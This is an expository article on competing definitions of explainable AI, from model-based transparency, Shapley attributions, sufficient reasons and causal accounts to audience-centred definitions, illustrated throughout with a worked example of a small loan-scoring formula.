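# Definitions of explainable AI and their use of human reasoning in design

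## What an AI explanation is and why its definition is disputed

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to help people understand what AI systems do and why. Most of its work concerns machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. The field aims for explainability, but the researchers, engineers and regulators who want it disagree about what it is. Some treat it as a property of the model, whose workings must be open to inspection. Others define it by its effect on the person who receives the explanation, the explainee, who must come away understanding something. Standards bodies and lawmakers have added their own definitions. The related term "interpretability" adds to the confusion. Zhong (2026) observes in *GFGE* that some authors distinguish it from explainability and others use the two words interchangeably.

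### Accurate and still opaque

In ordinary software, a programmer writes each step, so at some point somebody knew why the program does what it does. The developers of a neural network instead choose a structure, a body of data and a training procedure. The procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only this process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the error, regardless of whether people can interpret the result.

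The size of general-purpose AI models also makes them hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these models have billions or trillions of parameters and spread what they represent across many neurons, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. Examining neurons one at a time does not help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

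Even a small network can reach correct answers by a method nobody expected. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A model can also be accurate for a bad reason. Some image models recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a test set full of similar photos would not reveal the fault.

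### What people want to know

The fish case is a problem for developers, who want to find out what a model is relying on so that they can fix it. A doctor or loan officer only needs to judge whether to follow a particular recommendation. A person whom the system has turned down may want grounds for an appeal, or something to change before applying again. An auditor wants to know how the system treats everybody.

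Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project, allowing more than one answer. Of the respondents, 58.8% cited understanding patterns in data, 58.8% enhancing trust, 52.9% debugging, and 8.8% (three people) compliance with regulations. The sample is small and consists of people who had used the methods themselves, so the results reflect what builders want and give little information about the people who receive the explanations.

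Someone appealing an AI system's decision may need information that a description of the computation doesn't contain. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review of the field for DARPA, the US defence research agency, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) discuss the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions are consistent with a legal or moral code. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) use the word "justification" for reasons why a user should accept a decision, and they note that these reasons need not be connected to how the system reached it.

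### A lender's score and six kinds of explanation

A very small model is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a lender scores each applicant in whole numbers:

score = 2 × income band − 3 × missed payments + years in job

The income band runs from 1 to 3, missed payments from 0 to 3 and years in the job from 0 to 5. The lender approves applicants who score 4 or more. One applicant is in the top income band, has missed one payment and started their job this year. Their values are 3, 1 and 0, so they score 6 − 3 + 0 = 3. The lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks, "Why was I refused?"

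Nothing here is opaque, and the question still has several correct answers. They correspond to the main kinds of explanation in the field, most of which appear in the overviews by Moshkovitz and colleagues and in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025):

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output: +6 for income, −3 for the missed payment, 0 for years in the job.
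- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change: one year in the job would have brought the score to 4, and a clean payment record would have brought it to 6.
- A prototype explanation points to a typical or similar case, say an earlier applicant with the values 3, 2, 1, who scored 1 and also got a refusal.
- A rule states conditions from which the output follows: one missed payment and no years in the job mean refusal at any income, because even the top band yields only 3.
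- Written reasoning is the text that a language model produces on its way to an answer, its "chain of thought"; a lender that used such a model might have a paragraph weighing the salary against the missed payment.
- A description of internal mechanisms sets out the computation between input and output, which for this lender is the formula itself and for a neural network is a research project.

The rule in that list is stronger than most because it gives a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Neither value in the set is enough alone. This applicant would score 8 with one missed payment and five years in the job, and 6 with a clean record and no years in the job.

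A single kind of explanation can also give two correct answers. The attribution above measures each input from zero, and its values add up to the score of 3. If each input is measured from the middle of its scale instead (an income band of 2, 1.5 missed payments, 2.5 years in the job), income contributes +2, years in the job −2.5, and the missed payment +1.5. These values add up to 1, the amount by which the applicant's score exceeds the midpoint score of 2. In the first attribution, the missed payment is the only input that counts against the applicant. In the second, it counts in the applicant's favour, because one missed payment is fewer than 1.5, and only the short time in the job counts against them. Moshkovitz and colleagues remark that feature-based explanations have no formal gold-standard definition. Such a definition would have to specify the starting point, among other things.

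Both counterfactuals are true, but they aren't equally useful. The applicant can wait a year but can't go back and make a missed payment on time. However, an applicant who believes the record is wrong would want to hear about the missed payment first, because they could dispute it in an appeal.

The right explanation also depends on what the applicant is comparing the refusal with. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation always answers a why-question that compares possibilities, though the comparison is sometimes unstated. Suppose the applicant is thinking of a colleague with the same salary and the same single missed payment who got the loan after two years in the job, with a score of 5. Then the answer is the difference in time in the job. If the colleague instead started on the same day as the applicant and has a clean record, the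 answer is the applicant's missed payment. The refusal and the formula are the same in both cases. An explanation that answers "why this and not that?" is called contrastive.

A decision can have many correct explanations, but not every explanation is correct. People half expect a lender to say "Your income is too low," but that is false for this applicant, who is already in the top income band. The explanation has plausibility (how convincing it seems to people) but lacks faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model computes).

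### One decision or the whole model

Apart from the formula, everything the applicant has heard so far is a local explanation, which accounts for one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all its inputs. The lender's three inputs have 72 possible combinations, and the formula approves 27 of them. It never approves anyone with three missed payments, and one missed payment cancels out three years in a job. An auditor could use this description. The applicant could too, with some arithmetic, but only because the model is so small.

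A second distinction concerns where the explanation comes from. Some models are simple enough to read, so the model itself serves as the explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* includes linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule-based learners in this group. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method that accounts for a model's output after the model has been trained. Suppose the lender buys its score from a supplier who keeps the formula secret. An outsider can still submit invented applicants, change one value at a time and build an explanation from the scores that come back. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, do this in more elaborate ways. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one case, and SHAP averages what a feature adds to the output over the possible combinations of the other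 features.

The outsider could try all 72 possible inputs and describe the supplier's behaviour exactly. Nobody can try every possible photograph or paragraph of text, so a post-hoc method has to sample and approximate, and its explanation may not match the model's behaviour. For the largest systems, there is often little alternative to such methods. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classes most techniques for language models as post-hoc, and Moshkovitz and colleagues, who prefer a readable model wherever one is feasible, know of no readable design for a large language model.

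*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) stresses that the two distinctions are independent. A post-hoc method may describe one decision or the whole model, and a readable formula describes both.

### From rule traces to deep learning

The argument over what should count as an explanation is older than deep learning. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) for advising doctors on infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the team's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, and the command developed into two,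 WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. In response to WHY, it prints the rule that needs this fact, with the conditions it has already established. A second WHY displays the higher goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW displays the grounds for an earlier conclusion, which are sometimes only that the user said so.

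A trace of this kind is faithful because it prints the rules the program used, but it still didn't explain enough for users. One MYCIN rule suggested a fungal infection if the patient lived in the San Joaquin Valley in California. The program could display the rule but, as Mueller and colleagues explain, its model of disease did not include how living there leads to an infection. The MYCIN team also found that simple questions, like the refused applicant's, could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had been said earlier. Physicians cared a great deal about explanations. In 1988, the computer scientists Johanna Moore and William Swartout discussed a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for diagnostic systems. Explaining decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

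Interest in explanation then declined along with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues call the years from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". Deep learning ended it, because people outside the laboratories, and often the developers themselves, could not tell how the new systems reached their decisions. Explanation had also become harder, since MYCIN's rules came from experts and were fairly easy to translate back into English, whereas a deep network has no such rules.

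### A shared definition and a design guided by human reasoning

This history has led to two ambitions, the first of which is to agree on what explainability means. Rosenfeld and Richardson consider an accepted, unified definition very important, and propose defining explainability as the human user's ability to understand the system's logic. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) pursues the same aim for engineers, who have to specify what a system must do before they can build or check it.

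*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that some scholars define explainability by the features that influence an output, and others by everything that makes an AI system more understandable to people. The lender could meet the first definition by giving the applicant three numbers, but it might have to talk with the applicant to meet the second.

The deeper disagreement is over whether an explanation must describe the model or help its audience understand. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) favors models whose decision process developers and domain experts can understand directly, and regards explanations from a second, approximate model as often unfaithful. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) instead defines an explanation as information that contributes to a given person's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal. Rosenfeld and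 Richardson repeat an example that shows the difference. Most people cannot trace how a neural network scores the similarity of two pictures, but showing them the pictures can serve as the explanation. That may be enough under the audience-based definition, but not under the model-based view, because the pictures explain nothing about the network.

Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that there is "no consensus" on what an explanation is, but they propose a definition for each purpose, with separate requirements for debugging, auditing or supporting a decision. On this view, the lender's developer and the refused applicant would not need to share a definition.

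The other aim is to design explanations around how people reason. Moore and Swartout argued in 1988 that explanation programs should take their strategies from the explanations people naturally write, and adapt them to the user and the dialogue. Randy Teach, an educational psychologist on the MYCIN project, ran an experiment on how physicians explain their reasoning to one another. The DARPA review by Mueller and colleagues applies the idea to machine learning and collects psychological findings on explanation for designers to use.

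An explanation designed to fit how people think could describe a process that a trained network never carries out. Scott and colleagues held that a consultation program need not imitate human reasoning, provided it uses the same or similar knowledge to reach the same or similar answers. MYCIN met that condition because its rules came from specialists. A trained network may not meet it, and the network that added numbers using Fourier transforms did not. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers have to reverse-engineer such systems to find concepts and mechanisms that people would not have thought of. Moshkovitz and colleagues draw on philosophy and psychology to decide what an explanation is, but they would judge an explanation by whether it helps people do a particular task better, not by whether people find it plausible or satisfying.

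## Definitions that place explainability in the model

The case for placing explainability in the model starts from people being unreliable judges of explanations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that experts may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a pattern nobody has noticed yet, or accept a false one because it agrees with what they already think. If an explanation counts as good whenever people feel that they understand it, then a false but persuasive explanation can count as good. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

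If explainability is a property of the model, anyone with access to the model can check it and repeat the check, and developers can build towards it. Such a property also helps with appeals. Lipton thinks an explanation is only useful for contesting a decision if it makes claims that could turn out to be false. An applicant refused a loan can dispute "You missed one payment" but can do little with "Our system considered your circumstances."

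Even some definitions that start from the audience have moved in this direction. After a case study, *In Terms of Explainability* tightened its definition of an explanation. The information must now be provably correct and must measurably help a representative of the target group understand.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton finds that researchers use "interpretability" to mean several different things. One is transparency, which means understanding how the model works. This understanding can concern the whole model, its parts or its training.

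Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's formula meets this test easily. Decision trees are less clear-cut, because a huge tree may still reach each prediction by a short path. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of the test, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

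Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. In the lender's formula, for example, the −3 is the penalty for a missed payment. A linear model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs fails this requirement. Even plain inputs can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

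Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training will settle on a single solution for linear models, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton uses this division to argue against the common belief that simple types of model are interpretable and neural networks are not. A person can't work through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. A linear model often needs engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and these make it lose decomposability.

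Researchers still sort models this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the three notions as levels, so a simulatable model also has the other two properties. That seems oversimplified, since a person could work through a short formula without knowing what its inputs stand for.

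Simulatability also depends partly on the user, because "reasonable time" varies from person to person. Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that this ambiguity can only span several orders of magnitude. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability, and measures it by giving people multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output. A developer can count the terms in a formula without consulting users, but the count only indicates simulatability if someone has first found out how many terms people can manage.

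### Models that are readable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build readable models from the start. For Rudin, an interpretable model is one whose form the developer has constrained, so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. A lender might require that another missed payment never raises the score. Rudin doesn't think there can be one definition for all domains, but within a domain the constraint can be precise enough to go into the training objective. To learn a list of rules, for example, an algorithm can minimise

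share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation. An explanation commonly means a second model that reproduces most of the original's behaviour. Rudin's objection is that a second model that reproduced all of it would make the original unnecessary, while one that doesn't is wrong in some cases, and a user can't tell which. If the second model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it gives a wrong account of one case in ten.

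High agreement isn't enough either, because the second model may use different inputs to reach the same outputs. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, the lender's young applicants have had less time to build up years in a job, so "refused because they are young" might match many of its decisions even though the formula doesn't contain age.

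Rudin disputes that readable models usually predict less accurately than black boxes. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

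Rudin explains such results by arguing that limited data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, called a Rashomon set, and that a large set probably contains a readable model. Her claim about how often such sets are large is a conjecture. The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, such as a lender's records. For images, Rudin's colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with learned prototypes, and these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

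Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds only for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. The statement "One missed payment and no years in the job mean refusal at any income" is exactly true of the lender's formula and much shorter than a description of all its behaviour. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* excludes such statements from "explainable AI" by definition, because its glossary reserves the term for second models and estimates of importance whose faithfulness is lacking or unknown. Researchers who define explanation formally look for statements that are exact without reproducing the model.

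### Dividing the score among the inputs

One family of definitions treats an explanation as a division of the output among the inputs. The mathematics comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide what it has earned together, and set four conditions, or axioms. In terms of a model, they are:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the difference between this output and a reference output.
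- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get equal contributions.
- Null player: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two scores, an input's contribution is the sum of its contributions to each.

Shapley proved that exactly one division meets all four conditions. The calculation starts from the reference case and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. Each input's share is the change in the output when that input is switched, averaged over every possible order.

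Suppose the lender's average applicant is in income band 2, has no missed payments and has spent two years in the job, which gives a score of 6. The refused applicant is in band 3, has one missed payment and has spent zero years in the job, which gives a score of 3. Switching from the average applicant's values to the refused applicant's changes the score by +2 for the income band, −3 for the missed payment and −2 for the years in the job. These contributions add up to −3, the difference between the two scores. The order of the switches doesn't affect the contributions here because the formula only adds.

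The contributions change if the applicant asks about the decision instead of the score. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the difference to divide is −1. When the missed payment comes first, then income, then years in the job, the decision goes from approval to refusal, back to approval, and then to refusal again. Over the six possible orders, the missed payment turns approval into refusal five times, the years in the job do so twice, and income turns refusal into approval once. Their contributions are therefore −5/6, −2/6 and +1/6, respectively. The missed payment now weighs two and a half times as much as the short time in the job, up from one and a half times.

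Shapley's theorem therefore guarantees a unique answer only after somebody has chosen the quantity to explain and the reference case. The axioms don't settle either choice, and a different reference case can make the missed payment count in the applicant's favour, as in the introductory example. So Zhong wants every SHAP explanation to come with a record of the background population used to compute it.

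### Reasons that guarantee the decision

A definition based on logic doesn't need a reference case. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) reviews explanation in the parts of AI that reason with symbols, and sorts explanations by the question they answer. Attributive explanations answer "why?", contrastive ones answer "why not?" or "what if?", and actionable ones tell the user how to get a better outcome. For a classifier, logic can make the attributive and contrastive kinds exact and show how they are related.

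The attributive kind is the sufficient reason, which logicians call an abductive explanation. The only sufficient reason for refusing this applicant is the combination of one missed payment and zero years in the job. Together they guarantee refusal at any income, but neither does so alone.

A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs that can flip the decision if they change, where no smaller part of the set could do so. This applicant has two, the missed payments and the years in the job. Changing either the first to zero or the second to one is enough alone to bring approval.

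Sufficient reasons and smallest changes determine each other through minimal hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave one of those sets without a match. In this example, the smallest changes are {missed payment} and {years in job}. Their only minimal hitting set is {missed payment, years in job}, which is the only sufficient reason. Conversely, either input alone is a minimal hitting set for that sufficient reason, which gives the two smallest changes.

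This relation between sufficient reasons and smallest changes holds for any classifier. If some inputs are fixed and the rest can vary, the decision can flip only if the inputs that vary include a smallest change. So the fixed inputs guarantee the decision exactly when they contain at least one input from every smallest change. The same argument works with sufficient reasons and smallest changes exchanged, so an auditor who has every sufficient reason for a decision can work out every smallest change without consulting the model again. Raymond Reiter used a relation of this kind in 1987 to find the faulty parts of a device.

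A second applicant is in the lowest income band, has missed two payments, started work this year and scores −4. No single change would bring approval, but suitable changes to any two of the inputs would. Fixing any two inputs at their current values guarantees refusal, whatever the third is. The definition therefore allows three sufficient reasons, all equally correct, and logic provides no grounds for choosing one.

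The guarantee also covers every combination of values, including those that no real applicant has. The lender can easily check all 72 combinations, but a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Sufficient reasons and Shapley contributions can differ without contradicting each other. The first applicant's income contributed +2 to the score compared with the average applicant, but it appears in no sufficient reason because it made no difference to whether refusal was certain.

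### Causes and mechanisms

Shapley values and sufficient reasons need only a table of inputs and outputs. Causal definitions also use equations that describe how one variable depends on another. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave the best-known version in 2005. They start from the everyday test of whether the outcome would have been different without the factor. For the first applicant, the missed payment and the short time in the job both pass this test. Income doesn't, because a different band could only have lowered the score.

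The everyday test fails for the second applicant because no single change would have brought approval, which would leave the refusal with no cause. Halpern and Pearl allow the test to be applied with other variables changed, within limits they specify. If this applicant had missed no payments, the score would be 2, and one more income band would have brought approval, so the low income counts as a cause. By similar reasoning, the missed payments and the short time in the job are also causes. Halpern and Pearl then define an explanation relative to what a person already knows, so even this formal definition includes the explainee.

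Causal equations also matter outside the model, where changing one input may change another. An applicant with the values 2, 1, 2 scores 3, and under the formula, moving to income band 3 would raise the score to 5. But if the applicant can only earn more by changing jobs, the years in the job fall to zero and the score returns to 3. Haufe and colleagues describe work by Karimi and others that defines good advice as the smallest set of real interventions that would change the output. Karimi and others also showed that finding this set generally requires perfect knowledge of how the data were generated, which people rarely have.

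Researchers have all the equations inside a neural network but find them hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can observe every particle but still has to work out how the whole system behaves. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the practice of producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, such an explanation is about the network itself, refers to structures that really exist in it, traces step by step how they produce the output, and could fail a test.

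They also call such an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own over a given range of inputs. Matching outputs is not enough, because a list of the lender's decisions for all 72 possible applicants would agree with the formula every time without describing how it works. A more serious error would be to say that the network that learned modular addition through Fourier transforms adds and carries like a person. That explanation could predict every answer and still be false.

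Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has one ideal explanation of this kind, which researchers should aim to find. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a separate conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new cases. They say mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this conjecture is false. The field's basic concepts are also unsettled, and in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that it needs philosophers as continuing partners to clarify them.

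### Attempts at one theory

Some researchers want a single theory that covers all these kinds of explanation. In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) use category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine. In their framework, an explainer takes data and parameters and returns an output and an explanation. The explanation is either a set of sentences in a formal language or an interpretation that gives such sentences meaning. For example, "One missed payment and no years in the job imply refusal" is an explanation of the first kind, and a table of the cases in which that sentence is true is an explanation of the second kind.

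The framework gives familiar labels exact meanings. A post-hoc explainer is one whose inputs include a trained model's output, and a model-agnostic explainer is one whose inputs don't include the model's parameters. The framework also lets researchers compare forms of explanation. For example, a heat map over an image and a LIME bar chart can express the same things if they cover the same number of features, because each translates into the other. A user study comparing them would therefore test their visual presentation.

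The paper works through definitions and examples, and borrows its main theorem, that changing notation preserves truth. Its definition of an explanation doesn't require the explanation's sentences to be true of the model. "Your income is too low" is a well-formed sentence about the lender's applicants, so it would count as an explanation if an explainer produced it, even though it is false. The paper leaves the definition of "understandability" to future work.

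Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, set a stricter test. They define an interpretable model by four conditions, each of which requires something to stay the same when the description changes:

- The user's prediction from a translated input matches the translation of the model's output.
- The model keeps all the information that the task needs and discards the rest.
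- The model's concepts mean the same as the user's.
- The model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about.

The last condition makes interpretability depend on the user. Suppose a model tends to answer yes when exactly one of two facts is true. A student who can only think in terms of adding up evidence can't reproduce it, but a researcher who also thinks in terms of thresholds can, so the model is interpretable only for the researcher. The lender's formula should be interpretable for anybody who is comfortable with small whole numbers. The paper does not prove its hypothesis that the four conditions are enough. It also takes as given which models a user can reason about.

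Haufe and colleagues think explainable AI lacks a standard of correctness. They object that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance. They require that a feature get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the model's prediction target.

Popular methods break this rule because of what statisticians call suppressor variables. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but blood pressure also rises with age. The best model subtracts the effect of age to isolate the effect of the disease. If a patient's reading is 25 units above normal and age accounts for 20 of them, the model computes 25 − 20 = 5. Measured from zero, the Shapley contributions are +25 for blood pressure and −20 for age. A doctor could easily conclude that age protects against the disease. Haufe's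 group and others have proved for simple cases of this type that LIME, counterfactual explanations and the usual forms of Shapley values all give weight to such variables.

The proofs don't depend on what people want from an explanation, but the conclusion that the methods are unfit for purpose depends on the assumption that people want to learn about the data or the world. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs is asking a different question, and they call for a separate definition of correctness for each purpose.

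Their objection also applies to readable models. Someone can follow the subtraction 25 − 20 and still misunderstand the role of age. Rudin states that researchers in the field use "explanation" to refer to how a model works, not how the world works. By that standard, the subtraction is fully transparent. A doctor who wants to know about the disease also needs information about the data.

Zhong's GFGE is the most inclusive of these theories and makes the weakest claims. It describes the steps that lead to an explanation and gives each step one of five roles. For the lender, the first three would be interpreting the data (what counts as a missed payment), the model (reading the formula) and the output (a score of 3, hence refusal). The fourth would be post-hoc analysis where necessary (a search for the smallest changes), and the fifth would be aggregation, or selecting what to tell this applicant.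 A graph shows which steps depend on which, and GFGE records the source, assumptions and limitations of every claim.

This helps in practice by making gaps visible. "One year in the job would have been enough" is true of the formula, but as advice it needs evidence that the applicant can keep the job for a year, and the record would mark that evidence as missing. Zhong proves nothing about the framework and supports it only by mapping existing methods to it, including a closer comparison of three. No second person checked the coding. A method that fits the framework may still produce false explanations. Zhong also defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable, which extends the definition well beyond the model.

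### Correct but unreadable explanations

An explanation can meet a formal definition and still be useless. A sufficient reason for an image might list thousands of pixels, and a Shapley explanation gives a number for every input, however many there are. Čyras and colleagues admit that a system is hardly explainable just because it works with symbols. Zhong notes that attributions can be mathematically sound and still mean nothing to a user if the features are unnamed internal quantities.

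Haufe and colleagues respond that researchers should first establish that a method correctly answers a well-defined question, and then improve other qualities, including how well the explanations suit human thinking. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether one method can always achieve both. This order makes sense when the alternative is an explanation that is easy to read but false. However, it could still produce a correct method that nobody can use, and only experiments with people would reveal that problem.

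Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard explanations as compressions that help people understand. A zip file would not qualify, because it is shorter than the original document but no easier to follow. Applying this view to neural networks relies on their conjecture that suitable compressions exist.

Rudin requires the model itself to be readable. People can handle only seven items at once, give or take two, so training should penalise model size. A model with many rules may still be acceptable if each decision needs only a few of them. Barbiero and colleagues argue similarly in their 2026 paper that a model isn't interpretable for a user who can't reason about models of its form. They respond to the complaint that their own mathematics is hard to read by saying that each condition also has an intuitive version.

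The definitions given by Rudin and by Barbiero and colleagues answer the objection most directly, because an unreadable model fails them. Applying these definitions also requires information that can't be found by inspecting the model. Rudin's limit of about seven items comes from psychological research on memory, and Barbiero and colleagues' test requires knowing how a particular user thinks.

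## Definitions that place explainability in the audience's understanding

Suppose the lender prints its whole formula on the refusal letter. One applicant works out why they scored 3 and what would have raised the score to 4. Another applicant with the same three values and the same letter doesn't realise that income band 3 is the top one, and decides to ask for a raise. The formula is equally transparent to both, so if only one of them has received an explanation, the difference must lie outside the model.

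The main argument for defining explainability by its audience is that people ask for explanations to understand something, and whether they succeed depends on who they are, what they are asking about and their setting. A developer could meet a definition that leaves these out without improving anyone's understanding.

A definition that requires actual understanding doesn't have to reward persuasive falsehoods, because understanding is different from feeling that one understands. This distinction also addresses critics' objection that people are poor judges of explanations. The second applicant may be quite happy with the letter, but asking them what a raise would achieve would expose the mistake.

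### Understandable to a human

The machine learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This is one of the best-known definitions based on the audience's understanding, and *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) lists it among a dozen competing definitions.

Doshi-Velez and Kim don't specify which human they mean in their definition, but they give more detail in their three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task, so loan officers would handle appeals with and without the explanations. At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the lender's decision from an explanation. The lowest level uses a formal stand-in instead of people, such as the number of rules in a model. They consider a stand-in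 most appropriate for kinds of model that have already done well in experiments with people. By that standard, Rudin's penalty on the number of rules needs support from such experiments.

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, classify systems by what they let the user do. An opaque system shows only its inputs and outputs. With an interpretable system, the user can study the mathematics that connects them. A comprehensible system outputs symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its answer, and the user works out how the symbols relate to the input. For example, a system that labels a photo "factory" might also list the objects it found there. A comprehensible system can also be opaque. A supplier could keep its credit formula secret but attach words such as "missed payment, short time in job" to each score.

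Doran and colleagues hold that the choice between interpretable and comprehensible systems depends on the user. A doctor, for example, tells a patient about the main indicators in the test results but gives medical colleagues the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis. Doran and colleagues also allow explanations to be incomplete, since a doctor may reasonably simplify them or leave out worrying details that don't affect the treatment.

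Doran and colleagues think that both kinds of system leave too much of the reasoning to the user. Two loan officers who read "missed payment, short time in job" could disagree about whether either fact alone was enough for refusal or both were needed. They therefore propose a fourth kind, the truly explainable system, which would combine the symbols with a store of knowledge about the domain and produce the argument for the user. They only sketch this system. Its reasoning engine would work from the model's symbols, so its argument could be logical and still differ from what the model computed.

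### The six variables of Chazette and colleagues

"Understandable to a human" gives little guidance to requirements engineers, who specify what software must do. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists, who had each written their own beforehand. Under the resulting definition, a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some explainer E can give A information I that enables A to understand X.

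Here is one way to fill in the variables for the lender:

| Variable | Refused applicant | Bank's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System (S) | The lender's scoring system | The same system |
| Aspect (X) | The decision on this application | Its treatment of all applicants |
| Addressee (A) | A person with no training in credit scoring | A specialist in lending rules |
| Context (C) | At home, deciding whether to appeal or wait | A planned review, with time and access to records |
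| Explainer (E) | The refusal letter | A reporting tool |
| Information (I) | One year in the job would have been enough, and so would a clean payment record | The formula and the list of approved combinations |

The auditor would learn almost nothing about other customers from the applicant's information, and the auditor's list might overwhelm the applicant. The lender could therefore be explainable to one but not the other, and under this definition one cannot say whether it is explainable until the variables are specified. The aspect needs particular care because the literature that Chazette and colleagues reviewed also includes explanations of a system's accuracy, its intentions and the information it has about the user.

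The explainer is the part of the definition most open to abuse, because almost any small system is explainable to almost anyone if an expert has enough time to explain it. In *Explainable software systems*, an extended version of their paper, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) discuss a diagnosis system whose findings patients can't interpret until a physician explains them. The definition allows the physician to be the explainer, which would make the system explainable to patients. For their own work, they prefer a narrower reading, in which a system meant for patients must be able to explain its findings to them without the physician. They let whoever applies the definition decide where the system ends, so a bank, for example, should state whether its telephone staff count as part of the system.

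Chazette and colleagues also treat explainability as a means to other ends. They list 57 qualities of a system that explainability may affect, sometimes for the worse. Explanations can distract users, reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. For example, an applicant who learns that one year in the job is enough may be tempted to give an earlier start date.

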